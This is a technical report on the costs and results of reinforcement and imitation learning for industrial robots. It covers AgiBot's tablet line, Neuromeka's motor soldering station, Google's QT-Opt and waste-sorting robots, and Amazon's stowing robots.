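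*WireCraft* therefore fits the argument that information matters as well as practice, but it also shows that PPO can learn insertion when it has enough of both. Neither project tested its policies on a real robot, and *WireCraft* allowed a generous 3 mm of clearance in its fixtures. IndustReal provides better evidence on real parts. Its simulation-trained policies inserted electrical plugs in 17 of 20 attempts. Five hundred trials is a realistic limit for a factory that trains on its own robot, but a poor basis for judging what deep RL can learn at all.

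#### No demonstrations or corrections

The most important omission is human help. When Luo and colleagues tried deep RL without demonstrations, it solved none of their connector tasks. With demonstrations and about ten corrections from an operator, the same general approach succeeded in 99.8% of trials.

Luo's HDMI result is especially hard to explain if deep RL has a basic limit. A second robot moved the socket around at random, and the policy had to find it with a camera and force sensor. After 25 demonstrations and 12 hours of training, it succeeded in all 1,637 test trials, taking 1.09 seconds on average. Two people doing the same task by hand averaged 1.04 seconds. In Voigt and Haddadin's study, where the socket stayed still, the best deep RL success rate on HDMI was 24.7%. Luo's system did less well with a metal key and no camera, succeeding in 87–92% of trials depending on how far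 off it started.

Corrections can also make training much faster. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports 99% success with a USB plug after 30 minutes, compared with about five hours for the method from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Voigt and Haddadin cite none of these three studies. Their general answer to the objection is that a person who demonstrates an insertion already handles the friction and bending correctly, so the demonstration contains the physical knowledge. That is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion much weaker in practice, because a firm does not need engineers to write a model of the insertion if 25 demonstrations can supply the missing knowledge.

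They also argue that imitation learning has not yet produced reliable results on real parts with clearances below a millimetre. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) comes fairly close, reporting an average success rate above 90% on wire-harness connectors after learning only from human demonstrations. That rate still leaves far too many failures for most production lines, so their argument about reliability holds for now.

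#### A known position

Both methods in the 22-task study were given the target position. This did not directly favour either method, but it removed the need to locate the target, a problem that deep RL can help with. When Luo and colleagues moved the board by hand during the insertion, their camera-guided policy still succeeded in over 95% of 50 trials. The Tactile Skill uses no camera during the insertion, and Voigt and Haddadin did not test how it performs when the target is in the wrong place.

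They suggest that an ordinary vision system could supply the position. That is plausible, but the camera would add to the cost, and any error in its measurement would use up part of a very small clearance. Without a camera, each part has to sit in a precise holder. The holders in the industrial trials were 3D-printed and probably cheap, but someone still had to design them and put the parts in. The Tactile Skill saves most of the tuning for a new part, but a policy that tolerates misplaced parts could also reduce the cost of fixtures.

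## AgiBot and Longcheer: reinforcement learning on a production line

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, announced in November 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on a pilot line at Longcheer Technology, which designs and makes phones and tablets for other brands. By June 2026, eight AgiBot robots were loading tablets into test machines on one of Longcheer's regular lines. A Longcheer manager said that these robots used reinforcement learning for one step, placing the tablet in the machine, and that the training took place away from the line.

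AgiBot does not appear to have published a technical paper on either project. The best guide to its method is earlier work by its chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, who also led the 2021 connector study described above. In 2024 Luo and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented HIL-SERL, a method in which a person demonstrates a task and then corrects the robot while it practises.

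### Hours of training with a person watching

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes four stages:

1. An operator steers the robot through the task and marks the moments of success. In about five minutes, this produces some 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure. A network trained on them then recognizes success, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and supplies the reward.
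2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, choosing a movement ten times a second. Meanwhile, a training program updates the Q-values and the policy from two stores of recordings, one of human actions and one of the robot's practice, and takes half of each batch from each store. This is *off-policy* learning, which can use actions that the current policy did not choose, so a few demonstrations remain useful throughout training.
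4. When the robot gets stuck, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The program adds these corrections to both stores. The operator steps in often at first and less as the policy improves.

Short corrections work better than long ones. If the operator keeps finishing the task for the robot, the program overestimates the value of the positions that came before, and training can become unstable.

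The engineers also limited the force of the robot's early, clumsy movements. The arm's controller works like a damped spring that pulls the gripper toward a target position. If the target is never more than a distance Δ from the gripper, the force cannot exceed

k·Δ + 2·d·Δ·f

where k is the stiffness of the spring, d its damping and f the number of control updates per second. After the training, the robot assembled a computer motherboard, and the computer started, so the practice had not ruined the parts.

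The researchers trained policies for 12 tasks, and each policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. The table compares five of these policies with an imitation-learning method trained with a similar number of demonstrations and corrections.

| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | Imitation learning | HIL-SERL cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% | 4.8 s |
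| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 100% | 79% | 3.3 s |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% | 6.7 s |
| Mount a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 100% | 2% | 7.2 s |

A hundred successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, but the advantage over imitation learning is far too large to be chance. Corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% on the memory module and to zero on the dashboard.

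The paper does not report the operator's total hours, but its training settings allow an estimate. The memory-module policy trained for 90 minutes, of which 53 minutes (32,000 steps) were movement and the rest went to resets, pauses and computing. The timing-belt policy needed 108,000 steps over six hours, in attempts of at most 20 seconds. A person reset the belt by hand for each attempt, which makes at least 540 resets.

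Having someone stay with the robot for all 90 minutes would cost $11 at the $7.25 an hour mentioned earlier for steering a robot, or $225 at an engineer's rate of $150 an hour. The graphics card would cost 77 cents. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) uses a large vision-language model to guide similar training, on a server with eight GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the server would cost $16 an hour, less than an engineer but more than a low-paid operator.

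Factory work would be harder in some respects. The robot started with the memory module in its grip, and it stopped before the latches closed so that it could easily pull the module out. Luo's team did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that such methods do not explicitly address visual changes such as different lighting.

### What AgiBot claimed in 2025

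AgiBot said its robots could learn a new skill in tens of minutes instead of weeks, and that a factory changing products would need only quick retraining and minor hardware adjustments, without custom fixtures. The company also claimed a 100% completion rate over extended operation, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025).

The announcement names Longcheer as the partner but does not identify the task. It also omits the number of attempts, the cycle time, the cost and any measured changeover. Without the number of attempts, the 100% figure is weak evidence of reliability.

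Training in tens of minutes is plausible for a simple task, since Wang and Wang reached 99% success with a USB plug in half an hour. The comparison with weeks is more doubtful, because AgiBot's figure of weeks probably includes designing fixtures and tuning a whole station, whereas the minutes cover only the training. Reprogramming a conventional robot took 5 to 200 minutes in tests by Perzylo and colleagues.

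The announcement on the trade site I-Connect007 calls the project the first use of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics. The Robot Report describes it only as AgiBot's first use of the technique on an active line. AgiBot offered no evidence for the broader claim. It described the conditions as "near-production", so the pilot line may not have been making goods for sale.

### From the pilot to six days of livestreaming

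The tablet line in Nanchang is much better documented. AgiBot's G2, a two-armed robot on wheels, began tests there in December 2025 and joined the main line in March 2026. It takes tablets off a conveyor, puts them into test machines and sorts the good ones from the defective.

In April, AgiBot (2026) reported a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and an output of up to 310 units per hour. One robot at that speed could handle at most 190 units an hour, so an output of 310 would require at least two robots. The success rate was "over 99%" on the company's website but "over 99.9%" in the news-wire version of the announcement (AgiBot, 2026). At $5 per failure, a 1% failure rate would cost $5,000 per 100,000 units, and a 0.1% rate would cost $500.

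AgiBot also reported that connecting the robots to the line took 36 hours, but that getting from the start of the project to mass production took four months. One engineer working full time for four months would cost about $100,000 at $150 an hour, although Chinese rates are probably lower. Much of this was the cost of a first installation, and later ones should need less work.

From June 23 to 28, AgiBot livestreamed eight robots doing this work. AgiBot (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%. The line finished a tablet about every 13 seconds, and the success rate implies between three and ten failed tasks. Each tablet required 3.7 tasks on average, so at the same rate, failures would affect about 37 of every 100,000 tablets. If each failure cost $5, the total would be $185.

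That is an excellent result, though AgiBot did not define a failure. The robot can lift a badly placed tablet and try again, and the company may count a placement that works on the second try as a success. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) adds that the published figures do not show how many engineers supported the robots, how long the robots took to recover from faults or whether they always kept up with the line.

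One fault occurred in public, when a robot lost contact with a test machine, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* that the robot moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. Engineers had fixed about 60 problems since December, including misread sensors that led to collisions and mismatched communication protocols that lost commands. Better training of the placing movement would not have prevented problems like these, which are part of the integration work every robot cell needs.

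### Where reinforcement learning came in

AgiBot's account of the livestream does not mention reinforcement learning, and the company's April announcement only lists it alongside simulation and computing on the robot. The clearest evidence comes from 朱 (2026), a reporter who visited the line and interviewed the deputy head of Longcheer's robotics business for *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活*.

The manager explained that the robot gets a rough position by reading QR codes on the line and the test machines with a low-resolution camera near its gripper. Force sensors guide the rest of the movement. The robot uses reinforcement learning when it places the tablet. It must judge from the forces whether the tablet is sitting properly and, if not, pick it up and put it down again. Training takes place off the line, and Longcheer then sends the result to every robot over the network.

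The June run therefore used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, at least for placing tablets. Neither company has said whether each tablet model or test machine needs its own training. Li Long, the head of Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that algorithm engineers still have to train the system for every new application. Longcheer has not published how many hours this takes, so the central claim of 2025, that retraining takes little time when the product changes, has not been publicly tested.

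It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning. Longcheer already uses many conventional arms to test phones and tablets. Its manager valued the G2 mainly because it can move to another job when orders fall, which a fixed arm cannot do. A fair test would compare the G2 with a conventional arm at the same station and include the cost of both, but neither company has published such a test.

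AgiBot has since used the G2 for other jobs. 第一财经's *智元精灵G2在龙旗科技产线承担喇叭BOX安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026) reports that the Longcheer robots began installing speaker units in November 2026 and that the same robot needed no custom modification, but it gives no training time or failure rate. G2 robots also load chip trays at JCET, a semiconductor company (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging*, 2026). At a Joyson car-parts plant, the robot cut the average cycle time from 18 seconds to 15.3, with a success rate of about 99%. These jobs are good evidence that the same robot hardware can work in several factories, but not that reinforcement learning makes switching jobs cheap.

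### The price of practising on the line

A robot that practises on a working line can reduce the line's output. The tablet line finished about 275 units an hour. If practice stopped the line completely, and each missing tablet meant an assumed $5 in lost profit, an hour of practice would cost $1,375. Half an hour would cost about $690, and the six hours that the timing belt required would cost $8,250, nearly three times the $3,000 allowed for a changeover in the break-even example. The loss would be smaller if the other robots could take over the practising robot's work.

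Training on a spare robot off the line avoids most of this loss. Six hours would cost $18 at the $3 an hour estimated for the simpler arms in the 22-task study. A G2 probably costs several times as much, and the factory would also need a spare test machine, but the total should still be far below the cost of a stopped line.

Telrandhe and Sharma propose a way to account for such costs. They record three quantities for each attempt: the time t, the total movement of the joints d (a rough measure of wear) and the number of times a person had to help, h. An attempt that improves the policy by G then has a net value of

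G − (λₜ·t + λ_d·d + λₕ·h)

where each λ is the price the operator puts on that cost. The robot should practise whatever offers the highest net value.

They have not yet run this rule on the robot, but in October 2026 they tested two simpler ones. When the arm kept trying as long as the cube was within reach, each success took 50 seconds of robot time, 7,690 degrees of joint movement and 2.3 seconds of a person's time. Returning to the starting position and checking the result took about a quarter of the robot's time.

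The second rule was to call for help after two failures in a row. Robot time per success rose to 57 seconds and human time to 10.4 seconds. Most of the human time went to retrieving cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, and five short sessions are too few to show that the rule itself caused the increases. The arm was not learning during these tests, so the times cover only its attempts and don't measure how long it would take to improve.

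The method can still show which cost is largest. If the robot costs $3 an hour and a person costs $150 an hour, a success under the first rule costs about 14 cents. If the same 50 seconds stopped the tablet line, the lost production would add $19. Where the robot practises could therefore matter much more to a factory than a faster learning method.

Another option is a digital twin, a virtual copy of the workspace. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) used cameras to keep one matched to the real scene. The simulated robot tries each job first. If it fails, it retrains with an operator's demonstrations, and the real arm moves only after the simulated one has succeeded. This avoids wear and collisions, but the real robot still has to wait during retraining. The robot also only had to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle, which involves none of the contact forces that make insertion hard to simulate.

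Demonstrations can also reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. The robot maker Neuromeka trained some controllers for its electric-motor line by imitation and added corrective demonstrations for situations where the robot had failed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that each task needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data.

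## Neuromeka's motor line: reinforcement learning tried and replaced

The Korean robot maker Neuromeka tried reinforcement learning on its own electric-motor line, then switched to imitation learning. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, which the company's engineers published in April 2026 and revised in November, describes the failed methods and the system that replaced them. The new system's robot soldered cables to 108 motors in a little over five hours.

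### Why people still soldered the cables

Machines on this line already wound the coils, dipped the circuit boards and welded the stators (the stationary parts of the motors). At one station, a skilled worker still pushed three power cables through holes in each motor's circuit board, soldered them and checked the joints.

A robot that repeats taught motions would struggle here. The motors lie on a table at random positions and angles, and the position of the holes varies slightly between motors. The cables bend when the gripper picks them up and again when they touch the board. The clearance between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm, so the robot has to correct for these variations precisely.

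A tray with shaped seats might have been a cheap fix for the random motor positions, but it would not have straightened the cables, which were probably the main reason the station had stayed manual.

### The methods that failed

In the conventional solution, software finds the cable tip, the hole and the tip of the soldering iron in a camera image, uses a depth camera to calculate their positions in space, and sends the robot through a series of waypoints. Neuromeka's depth cameras gave poor readings for thin or shiny objects, which included nearly everything that mattered at this station.

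The engineers also tried online reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises on real parts. It converged to poor solutions, needed a lot of human intervention, and repeatedly damaged the soldering tip and the cable ends.

The paper cites HIL-SERL, the method that succeeded in all 12 of its own tasks, as an example of this approach. The parts being handled probably explain some of the difference in results. A robot can pull out a memory module and insert it again many times, but a failed attempt can bend a cable and make the next attempt harder. Success is also hard to recognize at this station because a stuck cable looks much like an inserted one in the low-resolution images. If the reward were based on such images, a policy could earn it by stopping before the cable was inserted.

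Neuromeka did not include reinforcement learning in its later comparison of methods, so the evidence against it is mainly the engineers' account of their own attempt. Their account is good evidence that practice was expensive at this station, but it does not show that reinforcement learning would also have failed with a better-designed reward or a more cautious robot.

Imitation learning avoided the damage because the robot learned from an operator's careful movements. But copying demonstrations from full camera images was not accurate enough. Neuromeka adopted a version that receives the target hole's image coordinates and a small picture of the hole. A separate rule makes the robot try again when a cable gets stuck.

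### Learning only where the parts vary

The station has two robot arms, one with a gripper and the other with an automatic soldering iron. An ordinary program, the task scheduler, selects the next step. Taught motions handle the predictable steps, such as putting the motor in its seat and cleaning the soldering tip. Neural networks control the robot only when it picks up a motor, inserts a cable or aims the iron.

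| Learned part | Recordings | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the motor | 8 | 8 min 11 s |
| Inserting a cable | 185 | 19 min 34 s |
| Aiming the soldering iron | 50 | 3 min 57 s |
| Finding the holes in camera images | – | 9 min 7 s |

Picking up a motor needed few recordings because of how the engineers collected them. An operator placed the gripper in the right position above a motor and then steered it around at random while a camera on the wrist took pictures. The program knew the starting position, so it could label each picture with the movement that would bring the gripper back:

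correction = (current pose)⁻¹ · (target pose)

A pose is a position and an orientation. One recording of about a minute therefore produced many examples of how to correct an error, and nobody had to demonstrate a complete approach from every angle.

In production, the robot makes the predicted correction, takes a new image and repeats this until the next correction would be less than 0.5 cm and 0.5 degrees. It then lowers and closes the gripper. Separate software blacks out everything in the image except the chosen motor. For this step, the engineers first tried a general program that finds objects from a written description, but it often failed when the table was cluttered.

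Cable insertion is harder, because the robot must keep adjusting as the cable bends. Two fixed cameras watch the motor, and a small network marks the three holes in their images. The scheduler chooses a hole, and the policy receives a 60 × 60 pixel image of the area around it from each camera, along with the hole's coordinates and the gripper's position. The policy predicts the next ten small movements, and the robot carries out five of them, which takes a quarter of a second, before the policy receives new images.

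The small pictures make the three holes look similar, so one policy can handle them all. They also leave out most of the scorch marks and finished cables that could interfere with the policy. In a separate test, the engineers trained the soldering policy with ten demonstrations on one hole, and it could then aim the iron at a different hole on another motor.

The retry rule involves no learning. A load sensor under the motor detects when a cable is pressing too hard against the board. The robot then pulls the cable back by a random distance of 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again.

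The recordings in the table include the corrective demonstrations. There were five for insertion and 14 for soldering, and together they lasted less than a minute.

### The run of 108 motors

The robot worked for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting half an hour of stoppages. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables. An undisturbed cycle took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 for experienced workers, but the robot's times varied less. Workers sometimes took more than three minutes when they had to correct a mistake.

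The worker is faster on average, but Korean rules on working time change the comparison. The paper assumes a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work. The robot takes no breaks, although it slows down or stops when somebody comes close. The table applies these conditions to an eight-hour shift.

| | Seconds per motor | Motors in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, including breaks | 169 | 170 |
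| Robot, undisturbed | 159 | 181 |
| Robot, including pauses for people | 172 | 167 |
| Robot, also including the stoppages | 189 | 152 |

At the pace of the actual run, the robot would therefore solder slightly fewer motors than a worker. Its main advantage was that the worker had to return only every 10 to 20 minutes to load parts and collect finished motors, and could test motors in between.

The robot completed 322 of 324 cable operations, or 99.4%. Each motor has three cables, only one of them black, and both failures involved the black cable. The failures therefore affected two different motors, leaving 106 of 108, or 98.1%, without a fault. With so few motors, the true share of faulty ones could be as high as about 6%.

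Both failures happened because the insertion policy signalled success too early. The policy outputs both movements and an estimated probability that the cable is fully inserted, and the scheduler moves on when that probability exceeds 95%. The engineers trained this estimate by labelling the last 0.4 seconds of every demonstration as a success, which avoided manual labelling but only roughly matched when the cable was fully inserted.

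Neuromeka later added a rule that the prediction must stay above the limit for half a second. In tests where the engineers deliberately caused the error, the rule caught it every time. They also added checks for seven other problems, including missing cables and feeder jams. The weakest check detected only 78% of bad solder joints, so a worker still has to inspect the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

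A bad joint costs little if somebody notices it. Correcting one took about 55 seconds, or 38 cents of labor at an assumed wage of $25 an hour, compared with $5 per failure in the break-even example. A station where failures are this easy to repair can use a less reliable policy than one where a failed insertion ruins a circuit board.

Neuromeka put the motors through the factory's usual tests, hanging a 2.5 kg weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measuring the electrical resistance between them. It also asked 50 people to choose the two best-looking sets of joints from six motors, two soldered by the robot and four by people. The robot's motors received 78% of the votes, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. That is strong evidence about those six motors, but two samples are too few to show much about the robot's work in general.

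### Half the time, 5% more output

The paper also estimates that the robot would cut the time for this stage from 319 seconds per motor to between 160 and 176, but would raise total output by only 4.7–5.2%.

The 319 seconds are more than twice what an experienced worker needs for the soldering cycle. They probably include other work, such as the electrical test that the worker can now do while the robot solders.

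The small gain in output makes sense if this stage is a small part of the whole process. The figures fit together if one motor takes about 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes, to produce and the time saved at this stage comes straight off that total:

3,200 ÷ (3,200 − 159) ≈ 1.052

3,200 ÷ (3,200 − 143) ≈ 1.047

On that assumption, the stage accounts for about a tenth of production time, so even a robot that cut this time to zero would raise output by only 11%. A firm deciding where to train a robot should therefore look at the whole line first, because a large improvement at one station may have little effect on the factory's output. The worker's time could be worth more than the additional motors if the factory has other work for that person.

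### Working without a fence

The robot worked without a fence, which made loading easier. A laser scanner in the corner of the station measured the surroundings, and a neural network estimated where people or objects were. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when something entered an outer zone, which reached 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and stopped when something entered the inner zone.

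The engineers recorded the production of ten motors with workers present and used the data to compare safety rules. Their system added an estimated 9% to production time. A simpler rule, which stops the robot whenever anything comes within 0.2 m of the table, would have added 23%.

Nobody has certified the safety monitor. By the engineers' own analysis, the energy of an impact at the reduced speed could reach 0.295 joules, which is below the limits they used for the hand (0.49) and the chest (1.60) but well above the limit for the face (0.11). They considered contact with the head unlikely because the arms work at a height of 0.9 to 1.2 m, but a worker's head could be at that height when he or she bends over the table to load motors.

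The paper suggests slowing the robot to 43% of normal speed instead. Because impact energy falls with the square of speed, this would meet the limit for the face, but it would lengthen the pauses. Another factory would have to pay for certification or put up a fence, and with a fence the robot would have to stop each time somebody loaded parts.

### How the alternatives performed

Neuromeka compared its controllers with three other methods on the same hardware, with 150 trials of each task. The other methods were the conventional system based on depth cameras, imitation learning from full camera images, and π0.5, a vision-language-action model that Neuromeka adapted with the same amount of its own data.

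Neuromeka's controllers succeeded in more than 99% of trials on all three tasks. The conventional system succeeded in about 65% on insertion and soldering. Both π0.5 and plain imitation learning did worse than the conventional system on insertion. They could reach and grip a motor but often held it at the wrong angle, which would have misplaced the holes for the next step.

Pretraining did not make up for the small amount of data here, though the comparison was somewhat unfair to π0.5. The scheduler specified the exact hole for Neuromeka's own policy, whereas the written instruction for π0.5 referred only to "the corresponding hole". A clearer instruction might not have helped, since the engineers report that changing it did not change what the model did. More demonstrations might have helped, but Neuromeka wanted to collect as few as possible.

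The conventional system might also have done better with a precise industrial 3D camera, which the paper says could reduce the depth errors but is typically costly. The paper does not test one, so the 65% measures conventional software with cheap cameras. For picking up motors, the engineers assumed that an established industrial system would work almost perfectly. They still used a learned controller for that step, perhaps to avoid the industrial system's special camera and its calibration.

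A soldering trial counted as a success when the tip of the iron reached the right area, so the trials measured only aim. The production run is better evidence of the quality of the joints and of how well the whole sequence works.

HIL-SERL reported the opposite, with reinforcement learning far outperforming imitation learning. Neuromeka made imitation learning reliable mainly by controlling what the network could see and using ordinary software for the rest of the job. The 22-task study's result was similar in this respect.

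### Twenty minutes of data and a year of work

Each task did need less than 20 minutes of data, as claimed, but recording that data was a very small part of the project. The recordings in the table total 41 minutes, not counting the time spent resetting the parts between demonstrations. If each of the 243 demonstrations took a minute including the reset, an operator would need about four hours, which would cost $600 at the engineer's rate of $150 an hour used earlier.

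Development and integration on site took a year. One engineer working full time for that year would cost about $300,000 at the same rate, 500 times as much as the demonstrations. Korean rates may be lower, but the paper has five authors and its acknowledgments list seven other people who designed and built the workstation, so one engineer is probably an underestimate.

Much of that work should not have to be repeated. Neuromeka set up the same soldering process on a second workstation with different robots. It kept the scheduler, the type of controllers and the setup procedure, but had to adjust the fixed waypoints. The engineers also used the approach to brush sauce on pieces of chicken, which vary even more than motors. The paper gives no production figures for these two demonstrations, nor the hours either took.

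The cost of changing over to another motor is also unclear. The checks Neuromeka added after the run treat a motor of the wrong size as a fault and stop the robot. New demonstrations might take only an afternoon, but a different motor could also require a new seat, new waypoints and new tests.

Neuromeka had advantages that a customer would not. All five authors work for the company, which could test the robot in its own factory in Pohang. 설 (2026), in *실증 현장 찾아 지방으로…로봇기업, R&D·생산 거점 재편*, reports that it also plans a new plant in the city, due in June 2028, for robot production, research and testing. An ordinary motor manufacturer would have to hire engineers or pay an integrator, and might be less willing to let them experiment on a working line for a year.

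In June 2026 Neuromeka announced that it had finished verifying the motor process and was expanding industrial applications centred on its humanoid robot EIR (Shin, 2026, *NeuroMeka Begins Full-Scale Commercialization of Humanoid 'AIR'*). The run of 108 motors used two arms at a fixed workstation, so it provides little evidence about how a humanoid would perform. A much better test of whether the system is worth buying would be a few weeks of ordinary production at another company's factory, with a record of every repair and every hour of an engineer's time.

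## Warehouse picking and robot traffic: one system for many items

Neuromeka's engineers spent a year on a station that handles one kind of motor. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different items. At the $3,000 per changeover assumed in the break-even example, training a robot for each item would cost more than $3 billion. A warehouse therefore needs one system that can handle items it was not trained on. The operator can then copy that system to every station.

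Picking an item out of a bin is easier than assembly in some ways. The robot can grip the item wherever the grip will hold, and a failed attempt usually leaves the item in the bin for another try. But the robot rarely has exact data on an item's shape, weight or stiffness, and engineers cannot build a fixture for a heap of mixed goods.

### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google researchers trained a single picking policy on seven robot arms. Over four months, the arms made 580,000 attempts to lift objects out of bins. They practised on about 1,000 objects, with four to ten in each bin at a time. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during the working day, and the arms ran unattended at night and on weekends.

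The system assigned rewards automatically. After each attempt, the arm dropped whatever it was holding back into the bin, and a program compared camera images from before and after the drop. If the images differed, the gripper had been holding something and the attempt earned a reward of 1. Random movements almost never lifted anything, so the arms began with a simple script that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again. The script succeeded in 15–30% of attempts, and the learned policy replaced it once the policy's success rate reached 50%.

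The training used Q-values, which estimate future reward as explained earlier. To act on them, the robot must find the action with the highest value, and a gripper can move in infinitely many ways. QT-Opt searches by sampling:

1. The program draws 64 random actions and estimates the Q-value of each.
2. It keeps the best six and fits a bell curve to them.
3. It draws 64 more actions from that curve and carries out the best one.

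The robot repeats this search after every movement, up to 20 times per attempt, so it can follow a ball that rolls away or tighten a grip that starts to slip.

All seven arms sent their recordings to a shared store, and one network learned from all of them. When one arm dropped a slippery toy, the recording also helped train the policy for the other six. In the last stage of training, every arm received the updated network every ten minutes. Camera positions differed slightly between robots, so the program cropped the training images at random to keep the network from relying on one position.

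The final policy succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts on objects it had not encountered in training. A policy trained only on the stored recordings succeeded in 87%. The improvement came from about 28,000 further attempts with the current policy, which exposed its mistakes.

The 96% success rate is too optimistic for a warehouse, because the arms dropped each object back into the bin and could pick the easy ones again. In another test, an arm had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. It succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts but only 76% of all 30, and it emptied the bin in two of five runs. The last objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner. The same difficult objects cause many of the failures, so retries help much less than they would if failures were independent, when a second try would cut a 4% failure rate to 0.16%.

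The computing would be cheap at the prices used earlier. The longest training on stored recordings took 15 million updates at 40 per second on ten GPUs, or about 104 hours. The GPUs would cost at most $2,100 and the 14,000 processor cores about $14,600. The reported 800 robot-hours would add $2,400 at $3 an hour, for a total of about $19,000, excluding staff and failed experiments. The 800 hours allow only five seconds per attempt, so they may leave out some robot time, but tripling them would add less than $5,000 to the total.

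### Sorting waste in offices

Google and Everyday Robots, a robotics unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, then used a similar method for a harder job. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 mobile robots that sorted waste in three office buildings. Each waste station had trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and the robots moved misplaced items to the right tray.

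Most of the practice took place at stations that the team called robot classrooms, where twenty robots made 540,000 attempts in four months. Robots in the offices made only 32,500. The team also used simulation and a sequence of 15 tasks, from lifting any object to sorting one correctly, so that the policy had some early successes to learn from. After about a week of practice, the engineers retrained the policy on all the robots' recordings and sent the new version to the fleet.

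This project needed much more human help than the grasping study. People reviewed the recorded attempts and labelled whether the robot had sorted an object, and those labels determined the reward. At an assumed five seconds each, labelling 540,000 attempts would take 750 hours and cost $5,400 at $7.25 an hour. The team also trained a vision network on 30,000 labelled images to mark each misplaced object with a dot whose colour showed where the object belonged.

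The finished system sorted 84% of misplaced objects in the classroom tests. It sorted 59% without the coloured dots and 67% without real-world recordings. Without the recordings and starting from a poor policy, it sorted 46%. Labelled images therefore contributed much of the result, even in one of the biggest robot projects to use reinforcement learning.

In the offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 52–53% in two periods when the pandemic kept many workers at home. The reduction fell to 39% when more people returned and the waste became more varied. When the team set up the same prepared scene in the classrooms and the offices, the robots succeeded about 93% of the time in each, so the new building was not the problem. Real office bins contained things the classrooms did not, such as spilled liquids, overflowing trays and packaging too large for the gripper.

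The fleet also had little to do, making 3,803 visits to waste stations in 14 months, or about nine a day for all 23 robots. If ten of the paper's 40 authors worked on the project full time for two years at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier, their time cost $6 million, or nearly $1,600 per visit. Alphabet closed Everyday Robots as a separate unit in early 2023, during wider cost cuts, and moved some of its staff and technology to Google's research division.

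### What Amazon's robots learn

Amazon has published more about its working systems than most operators, and these systems rely less on reinforcement learning than Google's did. Its Robin robots pick packages out of piles. A model trained on production records estimates each possible pick's chance of success, and after a collision check, the arm tries the picks with the highest estimates first. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) say they believe this was the first large-scale use of such a method in production.

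The method is related to QT-Opt but simpler. When a job ends after one decision and success earns a reward of 1, the Q-value of an action is its probability of success. A program can learn that probability directly from past picks, without working out how much each of 20 movements contributed.

The most detailed figures are for Vulcan, an Amazon robot that stows items on shelves. Stowing is the reverse of picking, but the robot must handle the same variety of goods. The shelves are fabric bookcases divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep items from falling out. Amazon's workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

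A person first checks each item and places it on a conveyor. The robot chooses among up to 32 waiting items and 52 bins. One tool pulls the elastic bands aside. Another uses a thin metal plank to push the stored items together and feeds in the new item from small conveyor belts built into its gripper.

Neural networks trained on synthetic and hand-labelled images locate the items behind the bands and estimate their depth. Engineers programmed the set of motions, and ordinary planning software calculates the arm's path. Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

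| | Into free space | After pushing items aside | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Success | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| No stow, but the robot kept the item | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Dropped item, damage or other defect | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Average time for a success | 10.9 s | 13.7 s | – |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The design goal is 300 an hour, for 80% of the items in the warehouse. One person feeds three robot cells, which together stow 672 items an hour, nearly three times the manual rate. That comparison does not count the people who maintain the robots, pick up dropped items or stow what the robots cannot handle. Hudson and colleagues also estimate that if robots filled the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster and would not need step ladders.

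#### Learning which risks to take

Pushing items aside is slower and fails more often than stowing into free space. Based on the table and the paper's times for failed attempts, it would produce about 156 successful stows per hour, compared with 290 for free space. But pushing items aside fits more items onto each shelf unit, and replacing a unit takes about six seconds.

A later version of the software weighs these costs with the formula

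expected rate = p · (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) · N / (T + t₀)

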